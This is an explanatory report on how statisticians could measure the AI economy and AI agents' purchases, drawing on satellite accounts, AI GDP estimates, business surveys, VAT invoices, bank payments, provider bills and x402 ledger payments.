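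Statisticians count a subsidiary resident abroad as separate from its parent, even if it has no independence. A firm that incorporated its agents in another country could therefore turn internal work into recorded imports and exports.

Treating a household's AI agent as a separate unit could change GDP. Suppose a family pays an AI company $3 a month to run its shopping agent. Only that $3 counts as household consumption. If the agent became a legal person that charged the family $5 and paid the $3 itself, household consumption would be $5 and GDP would be $2 higher, although the shopping would be the same. Statisticians therefore have good reason to look for real independence before they treat an agent as a unit.

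Registration would change less, because a register naming the person liable for each agent would not give the agent any assets or debts of its own. Its purchases would still count as its principal's. The register would help statisticians find the principal's industry and country, which they cannot do for the unknown wallet. They would still have to ask the household whether the computing time was for the family or the side business.

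## Separate accounts for the AI economy

Statisticians can publish figures on AI alongside GDP without changing how they calculate GDP. They already do this for tourism, which includes parts of the airline, hotel and restaurant industries but has no industry code of its own. A satellite account gathers such activity from across the national accounts, using the same definitions and methods, so people can compare it with the whole economy. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis put the marine economy at 1.8% of US GDP in 2022 and the digital economy at 10.0%. These accounts can overlap. Software would belong in both the digital account and a future AI account, so adding their percentages would count it twice.

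### How BEA builds a satellite account

Highfill and colleagues describe how statisticians can choose the relevant product categories in the supply and use tables, isolate the part of each category that belongs to the theme, and use the tables to work out which industries produced it. Statisticians can then estimate the theme's gross output, its contribution to GDP, and the associated jobs and pay.

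Suppose the tables contain $1,000 million of computing services, $800 million from cloud companies and $200 million from telecommunications companies. Outside data suggest that 30% of these services are for AI. Without more detailed data, statisticians would assign $240 million of AI output to the cloud companies and $60 million to the telecommunications companies. If value added is 60% of output in the cloud industry and 50% in telecommunications, AI contributes $174 million to GDP. With an AI share of 20%, it would contribute $116 million. Both figures depend on the assumptions that AI makes up the same share of computing services in both industries and that AI computing uses the same mix of inputs as other computing, and neither is very likely to hold.

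To choose the products, statisticians need a definition of AI. The official definitions that Highfill and colleagues compare generally cover both hardware and software, which suggests including chips, software, computer and data services, and research. It is less clear whether building a data centre counts as producing AI.

Even a broad definition would miss much of what agents buy. In the investment adviser's task, the AI model's reading of the company filings would count as AI output, but the share prices would not, because they are an ordinary data product that people can buy too. To cover everything agents buy, statisticians would have to select purchases by whether an agent made them, which supply and use tables do not record.

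The data are thinnest for isolating the AI share:

- US trade statistics have dozens of categories for semiconductors, but they mix AI chips with other chips. Chipmakers' financial reports give revenue, though not always with US production separate from foreign.
- For software and computer services, statisticians could use the number of data scientists and similar workers in an industry as a rough guide. These people also do work unrelated to AI, so the result would be a ceiling.
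- In a 2019 survey for the US National Science Foundation, 2,590 companies reported spending on AI research, but the survey has not asked about AI consistently since.
- Market-research companies sell estimates of AI revenue. These can be expensive, and private data are usually less representative than government surveys.

It is also difficult to identify which establishments and industries produce AI, a problem Highfill and Samuels (2026) list in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Businesses may get AI free, which leaves no sale to trace.

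A new satellite account often takes years to develop, and BEA usually needs funding from Congress or another agency to do it. The account may then be hard to keep up to date. The latest edition of the digital economy account on BEA's *Digital Economy* page dates from December 2023 and covers the years through 2022, before any of the x402 payments that TRM Labs counted.

### Digital supply and use tables

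The United Nations draft chapter on digitalisation recommends a satellite account based on digital supply and use tables. These keep the structure of the ordinary tables but add detail on digital products and producers. Countries could list cloud computing as a separate product, for example. The tables also group some producers by how they do business, with separate entries for those that depend on online platforms to find customers and those that operate only digitally.

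The draft also defines transactions by how the customer orders and receives the product. A purchase is digitally ordered if the buyer places the order over a computer network, using a method designed for orders, and digitally delivered if the product arrives over a network. A purchase of share prices is both digitally ordered and digitally delivered, whether the adviser's agent buys them through x402 or an employee buys and downloads them from the vendor's website.

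Digital tables would therefore show far more than ordinary tables about what agents buy, but they would not identify the buyers as agents. If sales of cloud computing to financial firms doubled, a statistician could see the increase but would have to guess how much of it came from agents. Statisticians could easily add a category for purchases that software makes without a person's approval, but filling it in would be hard because sellers often cannot tell which purchases belong in it.

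### BEA's promised figures

BEA's director, Arora (2026), announced in June that the agency would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. The statistics are meant to estimate how much AI production contributes to US economic activity, including data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use.

BEA had not released the statistics by 24 November 2026, though it still described the release as planned for 2026. It now calls the subject the "SI economy", because a presidential order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. As of early September, BEA's *Release Schedule* ran to 23 December and did not list the statistics. The omission may not indicate a delay, since BEA has published other experimental estimates as working papers.

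The planned scope suggests that the statistics will measure the resources that go into AI more than the trade agents carry out. A boom in data-centre construction would raise the total even if agents bought nothing, and agents could trade much more using existing data centres, with little effect on construction.

For now, the official evidence is indirect. Highfill and Samuels compared industries that use AI heavily with those that do not. In their main model, AI is associated with higher productivity and lower use of inputs, but the results weaken when they assume a different date for when AI became widespread. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve find that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output, but find only small effects on economy-wide productivity.

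### The AI economy as an island

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, do not wait for better product categories. They imagine that all the data centres and AI research labs in the United States stand on an island, which imports electricity and human labour and exports the output of AI models. They then calculate the island's GDP as if it were a country:

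AI GDP = final products − imported inputs

The island's final products are the AI services it sells to everyone else and the models it trains for its own later use. These models count as investment. The island imports its chips and data centres, so installing them raises investment and imports equally and has no immediate effect on AI GDP.

AI GDP treats labour as an import, so it excludes wages, which ordinary value added includes. In BEA's example of the $25 code generator, the AI company pays $20 in wages. Its value added is $25, but it would add only $5 to AI GDP.

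Korinek and McKelvey have no sales records for the AI economy, so they estimate its output from electricity use. They use projections of data centres' power use to calculate how many hours each type of AI chip could run, then multiply those hours by the cost of renting the chip. They value US computing for AI at $36.9 billion in 2023, $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025. As a check, they made a separate estimate from worldwide chip sales, and they consider the two estimates consistent after allowing for the difference in coverage.

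They then assume that half the computing goes to training and research and half to inference. Companies disclose very little about the split, and Korinek and McKelvey describe their evidence for an equal one as anecdotal. To estimate revenue from AI services, they multiply the inference half by 1.5, a markup based on data about AI companies' profit margins. The markup represents the return on the trained models and the value of the software built around them. They provisionally set the labour needed to provide the services at 10% of the cost of inference.

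| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Minus data-centre labour | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Minus electricity | 2.3 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Minus labour for AI services | 1.9 | 4.5 | 11.0 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

The 2025 total is similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. It grew by about 145% in each of the last two years.

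This total depends less on the equal split of computing between training and inference than on the markup. Moving a dollar of computing from training to inference removes $1 of investment, adds $1.50 of revenue and adds 10 cents of labour costs, so AI GDP rises by 40 cents. If inference had taken 70% of computing in 2025, AI GDP would have been about $268 billion instead of $251 billion. With a markup of 1.2 instead of 1.5, it would have been about $218 billion, and with a markup of 2, about $306 billion.

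The markup also makes the revenue in the table an estimate rather than a count of actual payments. Many people use AI models without paying. Korinek and McKelvey see their method's inclusion of this use as an advantage, since statistics based on revenue miss it. But the method values a free answer as though the user had paid 1.5 times the cost of the computing.

Like ordinary GDP, AI GDP is a gross measure. The formula subtracts electricity but not wear on the chips, so part of the $251 billion is money the chips' owners will need to replace them.

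### Turning spending into output

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that real AI GDP, the volume of output adjusted for price changes, grew by about 2,600% in both 2024 and 2025. Nearly all of the difference between this figure and 145% comes from the deflator, the price index used to convert spending into volume.

Korinek and McKelvey's price index for inference uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. The data give the lowest price per million tokens in each tier of models, with tiers based on scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Korinek and McKelvey compare prices within each tier from one month to the next and link the changes into one index. A new top tier enters the index only in the month after it appears, so an expensive new model does not count as a price rise.

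On this measure, the price of a token at a given level of ability fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens as a year earlier. Models also wrote longer answers, using about 2.2 times as many tokens each year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives roughly 16 times as much output per dollar, which is a 94% fall in the price of output. Spending on inference grew about 2.4-fold a year. Multiplying that by the growth in output per dollar gives an estimated 39-fold annual increase in the volume of inference.

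The volume of training grew more slowly, at about ninefold a year. Computing for training roughly tripled, and better algorithms made each unit of computing nearly three times as effective. Because imports of electricity and labour grew even more slowly, real AI GDP grew faster than the combined output of inference and training.

In 2023 dollars, Korinek and McKelvey's real AI GDP for 2025 is $31 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. People use AI for minor tasks because it has become cheap, so valuing those uses at anything near the old price greatly exaggerates their value.

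Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. A model can do well on a standard test but help little with a firm's work, and people may use a powerful model for a task that a simple one could do. An index of the cheapest models also records savings that many buyers never make. If the adviser's agent keeps using the same model at the same price while a rival offers one with equal benchmark scores for a sixteenth as much, the index falls by 94% but the adviser's bill stays the same. Developers might also tune a cheap model to score well on the tests.

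Statisticians have faced this problem before on a much smaller scale. A quality-adjusted price fall of 20–30% a year is already unusual for semiconductors and similar products. Korinek and McKelvey cite work showing that official indexes understated how fast chip prices fell. They also cite the economist Jerry Hausman's estimate that leaving out mobile phones biased the US telecommunications price index upward by about 2.3 percentage points a year.

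With a far more cautious price index, one that fell by 50% a year instead of 94%, the volume of inference would still have grown almost fivefold. The evidence that AI output is growing very fast is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

### When a wrong price index changes GDP

Official price indexes could miss most of a 94% fall in AI prices without making measured US growth far too low. AI is mostly an input, and a wrong price for a domestic input does not change total measured real GDP as long as the prices of final products are right.

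Suppose an AI company sells $100 of answers to an adviser, who sells $500 of advice to households. Neither buys anything else. The next year both sums are the same, but the price of an answer has halved, so the adviser buys twice as many. The price and quality of the advice have not changed. The table values everything at first-year prices.

| | First year | Second year, price fall missed | Second year, price fall recorded |
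|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's value added | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Adviser's output | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Adviser's AI inputs | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Adviser's value added | $400 | $400 | $300 |
| Real GDP | $500 | $500 | $500 |

If statisticians miss the price fall, they understate the AI company's growth and overstate the adviser's by the same amount. The adviser did become less efficient in one sense, because it used twice as many answers to produce the same advice. Highfill and Samuels point out that such errors end up in each industry's measured productivity, the growth in output that changes in labour, capital and purchased inputs do not explain. GDP would still be right, but a comparison of the two industries would be misleading.

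The errors do not cancel when AI output is a final product, such as a household's subscription, an export or a newly trained model, or when it is imported. If the price of foreign AI output halved, the Spanish adviser still spent $20 on it, and statisticians missed the price change, they would subtract $20 of real imports instead of $40, and Spain's real GDP would be $20 too high.

The price index for the final product can also be wrong. If the extra answers improved the advice but the index did not reflect this, measured real GDP would be too low. Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound depends on this kind of error. They calculate that if all the improvement in AI passed directly into final output, it would add 2 percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025, in an economy that usually grows by 2% or 3% a year. They do not present these figures as a likely outcome, since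 nobody knows how much AI inputs improve final products.

Economists had a similar debate about computers and the internet after official productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s. Some suspected that the statistics were missing the benefits of digital technology. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) and Syverson (2017) concluded that the errors were real but too small to explain the slowdown. The slowdown also varied across countries in ways that did not fit the mismeasurement theory.

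Korinek and McKelvey accept that conclusion, and say that errors in measuring AI are probably not moving headline figures much today either. They argue that this could change. Better chips and free websites were useful only to the extent that people had time to use them, which limited how much the statistics could miss. AI may eventually remove that limit by replacing human labour instead of assisting it. A footnote in Brookings' *Counting AI*, a proposal for new US statistics, gives another reason for caution about the earlier results: Syverson's calculation focused on three computer-related industries, while much of the innovation in AI is happening elsewhere.

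The argument about replacing labour is plausible, but it may not mean that GDP will become less accurate. Korinek and McKelvey expect that the price of AI may stop falling so fast once AI competes directly with human workers. AI companies' revenue would then rise with their output, and ordinary statistics would capture much of the growth without a special price index. In that case, a separate AI account would mainly give finance ministries and central banks early warning, because they could watch AI capacity grow before it had much effect on wages, tax revenue or GDP.

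### Trade inside the island

Like ordinary GDP, AI GDP does not show purchases between agents. Its formula counts the AI economy's exports and investment, so what agents within that economy buy from each other cancels out.

Suppose B, C and D in the earlier chain of four firms are AI companies on the island, and A, which pays B $6, is an ordinary publisher. If each of the three AI companies also spends 20 cents on electricity and labour, AI GDP is $6 minus $0.60, or $5.40. As with ordinary GDP, the total would be the same if B had done all the work itself at the same cost, or if B and C also billed each other for data.

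Korinek and McKelvey's way of estimating the formula is even less sensitive to such trade because it starts from electricity rather than sales. The total includes the computing that B, C and D each use, counted once, but not the payments between them. A long chain of AI companies, each adding a profit to what it buys from the last, might charge more than 1.5 times the cost of the computing, which a fixed markup would also hide.

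The island's boundary also does not separate purchases by agents from purchases by people. When the adviser's agent buys share prices from a data vendor, both companies are off the island, so AI GDP excludes the purchase even though an agent made it. When the same agent pays for a model's output, the purchase counts as an export from the island, just as it would if an employee had typed the question. An agent's payment stays on the island and cancels out only when the agent belongs to an AI company and buys from another AI company.

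To see that trade, statisticians would need a table of gross flows inside the sector. For the three AI companies, it would look like this:

| Seller | Sold to B | Sold to C | Sold off the island | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | – | $0 | $6 | $6 |
| C | $3 | – | $0 | $3 |
| D | $0 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Total | $3 | $1 | $6 | $10 |

Of the sector's $10 of gross output, $4 is trade inside the sector and $6 is sales to the publisher. A satellite account that reported only gross output would not show this split. A real table would group companies by type, such as cloud companies, model developers, data sellers and firms that run agents for others. Sellers would have to report what they sold to each group. The table would still miss work that agents do for each other within one company, and it would include purchases by the AI companies' human staff unless sellers could tell them apart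 from purchases by agents.

Such a table would be most useful for noticing change. If sales inside the sector grew much faster than sales to everyone else, AI companies might be dividing their work more finely, building up capacity for later or padding their revenue. A regulator could not tell which from the table alone, but would know where to start asking questions.

### Counting use instead of money

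Brookings proposes to measure how much people and firms use AI without waiting for statisticians to price it. Its Generative AI Intensity Index, an idea it credits to the policy group SeedAI, would use the counts that AI providers already keep to run and bill for their services. Providers would convert text, images and other output into a common unit, the "normalized token equivalent", and match the totals to their customers' industries and locations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could set the rules for counting.

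The index could appear much sooner than a satellite account, and firms would not have to fill in new forms. Unlike most adoption surveys, it would also measure how much an industry uses AI. Brookings suggests that governments could treat a sudden rise in the index for legal services, for example, as a sign that demand for some legal jobs was about to change. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates are not broken down by industry, so they could not show such a rise.

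Tokens do not cancel out in the index the way payments for intermediate inputs do in GDP. If B, C and D each use a model for their part of a job, the index counts all three uses, so it would rise as agents hired more agents. But it would rise by the same amount if B alone ran the model three times. It would also leave out the share-price data and most of the processor time that agents buy, since neither is the output of an AI model.

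The industry breakdown could be wrong when firms buy AI through an intermediary. If the adviser rents its agent from a software company that pays the model's provider, the adviser's use would count as software rather than finance unless the software company passed on details of its customers. The provider would also have nothing to report when a firm downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers, though an estimate based on electricity could include that computing.

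Tokens are also an unstable unit. Answers are growing 2.2 times longer each year, so the index could more than double without anyone asking an extra question. If a new model solved the same problem in half the tokens, the index would show a drop in use. Statisticians could adjust for this, but they would face the same questions about quality that make a price index for AI difficult.

For the longer term, Brookings recommends that BEA add a category for AI services to its tables of what each industry buys. The category would include AI that a firm develops for itself. If an insurer used its own model to process claims, the tables would record a value for that service, much as if the insurer had bought it. This would keep agents' work visible when a large company moved it in-house. But statisticians would have to depart from their usual practice of not recording deliveries within one institutional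 unit, and they would have to estimate a price for a service nobody had sold.

An overseer could do little with the intensity index. To protect customers, Brookings wants providers to remove identities and combine the data by industry or region before sharing them. A competition authority could then see that financial firms had doubled their use of AI, but not which firms had asked for pricing advice.

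## Surveys, invoices and bank payments as source data

Statisticians fill supply and use tables largely from records that firms, tax offices and banks keep for other reasons. To place a purchase in these tables, they need six facts: the buyer's industry, the seller's industry, the product, the value, the period and the seller's country. They can fill a single cell of the use table, such as the data services that investment advisers bought in 2026, without knowing the seller's industry, but they need it to link the purchase to the supply table. They use the seller's country to separate domestic output from imports.

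Suppose the investment adviser's agent makes 20,000 purchases in a year, at an average of three cents each. It spends $300 on the output of AI models, $200 on share-price data and $100 on processor time. The adviser covers this by loading $50 a month into the agent's wallet. The table shows how much of the $600 statisticians could assign to these categories using each of four kinds of source.

| Source | Buyer's industry | Seller's industry | Product | Value | Period | Seller's country |
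|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US survey question on AI expenses | Yes | No | AI only, as one total | Yes | Year | No |
| VAT invoices | From the VAT number | From the VAT number | On the invoice | Yes | Invoice date | Yes |
| UK bank payments | Inferred from the account name | Inferred from the account name | No | Yes, including VAT | Month of payment | UK accounts only |
| AI providers' bills | If the provider knows the customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually a month | Yes |

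### What US firms report about AI

The Census Bureau asks about AI in two business surveys. One of them, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, samples about 1.2 million businesses (Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026) used this survey to estimate that 18% of firms had AI in at least one business function last winter, or 32% when weighted by employment. The Atlanta Fed's survey of business executives (2026) put the share of firms using AI at 78%. Soto, Thieu and Allen (*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, 2026) warn that different survey methods can lead to different conclusions about adoption.

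The questionnaire in the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) lists 15 business functions in which a firm might use AI, including "sourcing, supply chains, and purchasing". It also has a question on whether the firm bought cloud services or computing power to use AI, but none on how much it spent.

The other survey, the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, collects revenues and expenses. In its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (October 2025), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposed adding questions about AI. The main question would have covered all spending on AI products and services, whether a firm bought them outright, subscribed, paid by use or developed them itself. The foundation also wanted to test more detailed questions, including one on fees for using outside models and one on how much of a firm's generative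 AI spending supported AI agents.

The Bureau has since added a single question, which its *Content Changes Between the 2024 and 2025 AIES* lists as "AI technologies expenses" for most industries. Its *Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2026), a regulatory filing, puts the number of respondents at 358,750. Collection began on 30 March 2026, so the US should soon have an official figure for what firms spend on AI, though not for what their agents buy.

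At the same time, the Bureau dropped its question on capital spending on software, which the foundation had asked it to keep. Under ordinary accounting practice, a firm would probably leave a two-year AI licence out of its "expenses", and the survey no longer has a line for software investment where the firm might report it. The change matters less for agents' purchases, because payments per request are ordinary expenses.

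Even the foundation's question about agents would have measured spending on generative AI rather than what agents buy. The adviser would have counted the $300 spent on model output but not the $200 spent on share prices.

The survey also collects data from sellers on their sales by product, and for 2025 the Census Bureau is extending these questions from manufacturing to every industry the survey covers. Outside manufacturing, each firm sees the five most common products in its industry and two blank fields for others. The answers could improve the supply table, but sellers do not report which industries their customers belong to. A company with a new line of business, such as selling single answers to other firms' agents, would have to write it in or report it under an older heading.

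### Can a firm count thousands of tiny purchases?

The number of purchases is less of a problem because the survey collects a total. The adviser's accountant can add up 12 transfers of $50 and report $600 without looking at any of the 20,000 purchases.

Dividing the $600 is harder. Only the agent's log, or receipts from the sellers, would show that $300 went on model output. The accountant must also decide what else counts as an AI expense. For example, the processor time was used for a financial simulation that may have involved no AI, but the cloud company also rents out the same machines for AI work. If half of all advisers reported the full $600 and half reported $300, the industry's reported total would be 50% higher than its spending on model output.

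The transfers can also be counted in the wrong period. If the adviser loads money in late December and the agent spends it in January, the spending belongs in the new year's accounts. This would hardly affect one adviser's annual total, but it could distort quarterly figures if many firms topped up their agents' wallets before the holidays.

Agents might eventually make these questions easier to answer. An agent that labels each purchase with a product code when it pays could produce the year-end breakdown in seconds. But statisticians would first have to agree on codes that distinguish AI services from other computing, and firms would have to use software that applied them the same way.

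Both surveys also cover only businesses with employees, so they miss a one-person company that uses agents instead of hiring, however much its agents buy. Such companies are likely to be among the heaviest users of agents for their size, so the gap could grow as agents improve.

### Invoices and value-added tax

Under a value-added tax (VAT), each seller charges tax on its sales, and a registered business can usually reclaim the tax it paid on its inputs. Both sides therefore have a reason to keep the invoice. A structured electronic invoice is a data file that software can read directly. It includes the seller's and buyer's VAT numbers, the items, the date and the amount before tax.

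A tax office can use the two numbers to look up both firms' industries in a business register. It can then add up the invoices from one firm to another to get the flow between them, and add up those flows to get the trade between two industries. If the invoice lines are detailed enough, it can also divide that trade by product. A survey of buyers alone could not do this, because few firms know their suppliers' industry codes.

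Belgium had much of this information before electronic invoicing became common. VAT-registered firms there file a yearly list of their business customers with the total sold to each, and economists at the National Bank of Belgium have used the lists to map which firms supply which. The lists do not show what was sold, and they leave out customers who bought less than €250 in the year.

That threshold applies to the yearly total with each vendor, so small payments are still reported if they add up to enough. An agent that made 20,000 three-cent purchases from one vendor would appear on the list with €600, but one that spent €10,000 across 50 vendors, €200 with each, would not appear. If agents shop around more than people do, as easy searching should encourage, more of their spending could fall below such limits. Buying through a marketplace would make the spending visible again, but a marketplace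 that resold the data would be listed as the seller instead of the original vendors.

Small sellers can be missing too. EU countries may exempt businesses with yearly turnover of up to €85,000 from charging VAT. A company selling data at one cent a request could make 8.5 million sales before reaching that limit.

The EU is now moving to digital reporting under a package called VAT in the Digital Age:

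- Since April 2025, member states have been able to introduce electronic invoicing and digital reporting for domestic sales, as Irish Revenue's *ViDA and VAT modernisation* sets out.
- From July 2030, businesses must issue electronic invoices for sales to businesses in other member states and report them digitally.
- By January 2035, countries that already had their own domestic reporting systems must bring them into line with the EU's, according to VATupdate (2025), a tax news site.

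Member states still disagree about many definitions and practical questions. VATCalc's *July 2030* describes a third draft of the explanatory notes, from June 2026, with a final version expected in early 2027.

The reports may also contain less than the invoices. VATupdate says suppliers will send "header-level data", which normally means facts about the whole invoice, such as the parties, date and total, rather than each item. If that is the meaning here, a statistician with only the reports would know that a cloud company had sold something to an adviser but would have to guess the product from the cloud company's industry. Such a guess would be fairly reliable for a firm that sells only share-price data but poor for a large cloud company.

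Monthly bills add to this difficulty. VATCalc notes that after July 2030 businesses may still issue summary invoices, which combine several sales. A summary that covers one product for one month is detailed enough for statisticians, who would add up the purchases anyway. But when a cloud company combines processor time, storage and other companies' AI models in a single sum, statisticians cannot tell how much was spent on each.

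Purchases through x402 may never produce a business invoice, because the agent can pay without giving a VAT number. The seller may not know whether the customer is a business or a private individual, or which country it is in. The EU's 2030 reporting rules for cross-border sales between businesses will not help until sellers ask for the buyer's business identity or the payment software supplies it. The rules also exclude sales from outside the EU, so a Spanish adviser's purchase from a US model provider would be reported only if the provider sold through a subsidiary in another EU country.

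### Payments between bank accounts

The UK has gone further than most countries in using bank payments. ONS publishes the monthly value and number of payments from each industry to every other, using data from two systems for transfers between British banks. Bacs handles direct debits and many supplier payments, and Faster Payments handles transfers of up to £1 million.

The raw data are sparse. A sample in ESCoE's *Developing UK Supply Chain Data From Interbank Payment Systems Transactions* (2025), from a British research centre for economic statistics, has only the names and bank details of the two account holders, the date and the value. ONS and its partners first have to work out which accounts belong to organisations. They use three clues:

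- Some organisations have registered to use Bacs.
- An account name containing "Ltd" suggests a company, while "Mrs" suggests a person.
- An account that pays corporation tax probably belongs to a company, while one that receives welfare benefits probably belongs to a person.

When the clues conflict, the method gives more weight to the more reliable ones. Software then looks for the closest match to the account name in the official company register, which lists up to four industry codes for each company. Vocalink, which runs the systems' infrastructure, removes identities and adds up the payments before ONS receives them.

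The data for 2025 cover about 2.3 million organisations, just over 40% of the number thought to exist in the UK. An earlier edition, with data to 2023, covered only about 117,000. ONS does not weight the sample to represent the missing organisations, and it withholds some figures to protect confidentiality. The published flows still contain 97.1% of the available value when ONS uses 88 broad industries, and 89.3% when it uses the most detailed codes.

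ONS was able to test the data when a cyber incident hit a large carmaker in September 2025. Payments by vehicle manufacturers in the West Midlands fell by 60% between August and September, and their payments to makers of rubber and plastic products fell by 81%. Official estimates in mid-November put the fall in UK vehicle output at 28.6%. ONS argues that the payments could have given an earlier signal. That seems right, but ONS published this analysis only in January 2026, when it already knew what to look for. Payments by vehicle manufacturers also usually dip in September.

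The largest gap for a use table is that payments data don't show which product was bought. ONS cannot even separate payments for inputs from investment, taxes and subsidies, which may help explain why public administration sends more money than any other industry. A £120 payment may also cover a £100 input plus £20 of VAT that the buyer will reclaim.

The industry assigned to a payment can also be wrong. Companies choose their own industry codes on the register, and a firm with several lines of business may have all its payments recorded under its head office. Some accounts are used only to pass money along for others, and ONS cannot always identify them.

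Agents' purchases would raise nearly all these problems at once. If a British adviser topped up its agent's wallet by bank transfer, the data would show only a payment to the exchange that sold the stablecoins, probably recorded as one financial firm paying another. If the adviser topped up by card, or paid a foreign provider through Swift, the international bank messaging network, the payment would not appear in the data.

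Trade between AI companies would be hard to identify even if they paid each other by bank transfer. The industry codes date from 2007, so firms B, C and D in the earlier chain might all share a code with ordinary software companies. Their payments would then appear as payments within that industry, which are common. In 22 of the 88 industries, firms send more money to each other than to firms in any other industry.

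### What AI providers could share

A model provider that charges by the token has to record which account used which model, when and at what price. Its bills could therefore supply most of the six facts, and bills from a few large providers could cover much of the market.

Little of this data is public. Providers post their prices, but Soto and colleagues decided not to publish a series of token prices because large customers may pay different, private rates. They point to the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches use of Anthropic's models to job tasks. The index helps show what people do with AI but does not record sales to each industry. OpenRouter's price data, which Korinek and McKelvey used, have the same limitation.

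Statistical agencies already use private data on similar products. Highfill and colleagues report that BEA takes cloud-computing prices from one research company, 451 Research, and has used another's figures to estimate the value of cloud services. Coyle and Poquiz want agencies to set up data-sharing partnerships with technology companies, though mainly to learn how AI saves people time. To fill in a use table, an agency would have to ask for something closer to a sales ledger:

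- a tax or company registration number for each business customer, so that the agency could find its industry
- the amount billed each month after discounts, divided by product
- the country of the customer and of the company that sent the bill
- whether the customer uses the service itself or resells it.

Providers may not have all of this information. A customer can often open an account with just an email address and a payment card, and many small firms probably do. The provider would then need to ask existing customers for a registration number, and some would ignore the request.

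The question about resale prevents double counting. Suppose the adviser pays a marketplace $300 for model output, and the marketplace passes $280 to the model's developer. Adding the two companies' bills would give $580 of AI sales to users. If the marketplace reports that it resells the output, statisticians can record the $280 as the marketplace's input and the $300 as the adviser's.

Bills also omit use that nobody pays for. Coyle and Poquiz cite 2025 figures of about 15.5 million subscribers to OpenAI's standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users. Usage records would include the free users but give no price for what they received.

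When only a few providers sell AI services, data on their sales is easier to collect but harder to publish. The ONS already withholds data on payment flows that a few organisations dominate. A statistical agency with a similar rule might have to withhold figures for AI services sold to a small industry, or combine them with figures for other computing services.

### Do statisticians need to know that an agent paid?

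The buyer's own log is the only one of these records likely to show that an agent made a purchase. An invoice or bank entry looks the same whoever placed the order. A provider can tell whether a request came through its chat website or from a customer's software, but not always whether that software was an agent. An agent can also work through a subscription meant for a person.

Supply and use tables do not need to show whether an agent made a purchase. If a financial advice firm buys $200 of share price data, the data is an input to financial advice whether an agent or a junior analyst bought it. Statisticians would gain more from a product code for AI services and a reliable industry code for each buyer than from a mark on every purchase by an agent.

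Statisticians might still want to know how much agents buy, for instance to explain why firms are switching suppliers faster or why the prices they pay have moved away from list prices. Coyle and Poquiz argue that spending on software will give only some idea of the growing role of AI agents. A special survey could ask a sample of firms how much their software spent without a person approving each purchase, and statisticians could check some of the answers against logs. If agents made 30% of the data purchases in a sample of financial firms, statisticians could apply that share to the industry's total spending on data. They would need to repeat the survey often, because the share could be badly out of date within a year.

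## Payment records: what a public ledger shows

Statisticians get invoices and bank data late and usually with details missing. A public ledger lists every payment made on it, down to a tenth of a cent, and anyone can read it within seconds. Several companies and research groups have therefore tried to measure agents' purchases by counting x402 payments. Their totals for about a month range from $639,049 to $2.59 billion.

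### How an x402 payment works

The protocol is named after a reply code, 402 "Payment Required". According to Visa, the web's engineers reserved the code in 1997 for a time when paying for a page would be routine. Suppose the investment adviser's agent wants a share price that costs one cent.

1. The agent's software requests the share price, and the vendor's server replies with code 402, the amount and the address to pay.
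2. The software signs an authorisation to move one cent from the adviser's wallet to that address, and repeats its request with the authorisation attached. No money has moved yet.
3. A facilitator checks the authorisation and relays it to the ledger. The facilitator pays the network fee, known as gas, so the adviser pays exactly one cent.
4. The cent moves from one address to the other, the ledger logs that someone has used the authorisation, and the server delivers the share price.

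The ledger now holds the two parties' addresses, the amount, the time and the address that the facilitator used. It does not show what the vendor sold, what the adviser wanted it for, or whether the vendor delivered anything. Nor does it show who controls each address, or whether an AI, a simple script or a person started the payment. Of the six facts that statisticians need for supply and use tables, the ledger supplies the value and the period more exactly than any survey could, but none of the other four.

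The ledger does not even label a payment as x402. The request and the 402 reply pass directly between the agent's software and the vendor's server, so the ledger shows only a transfer by signed authorisation. Shops, exchanges and individuals use the same kind of transfer for other purposes, so anyone counting x402 payments has to decide which transfers to include.

### Finding the payments

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt so far in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*. They studied Base, the ledger that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed, for 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They counted transfers of USDC, the stablecoin that x402 buyers nearly always use, if the transfer used a signed authorisation and the address that relayed it belonged to a known facilitator. To identify facilitators, they combined two independent lists, which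 agreed on 29 of 30.

Either condition alone gives a very different total:

| Transfers counted | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All USDC transfers sent by any address that ever relayed a signed authorisation | – | $42.3 billion |
| All transfers by signed authorisation | 140.3 million | $772.1 million |
| Transfers by signed authorisation through a known facilitator | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |

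The choice of rule affects dollar totals far more than payment counts. Moving from the second rule to the third removes less than 3% of the payments but 94% of the money, because the third rule excludes a few very large transfers unrelated to x402.

### When honest buyers are also bots

Some of the 136.7 million payments may exist only to make x402 look busy. Financial markets have a similar problem with wash trading, in which a trader secretly sells to himself to make an asset seem popular. Investigators look for trades at machine-like intervals, long runs of identical amounts, groups of accounts funded from the same source, and accounts that trade in only one place.

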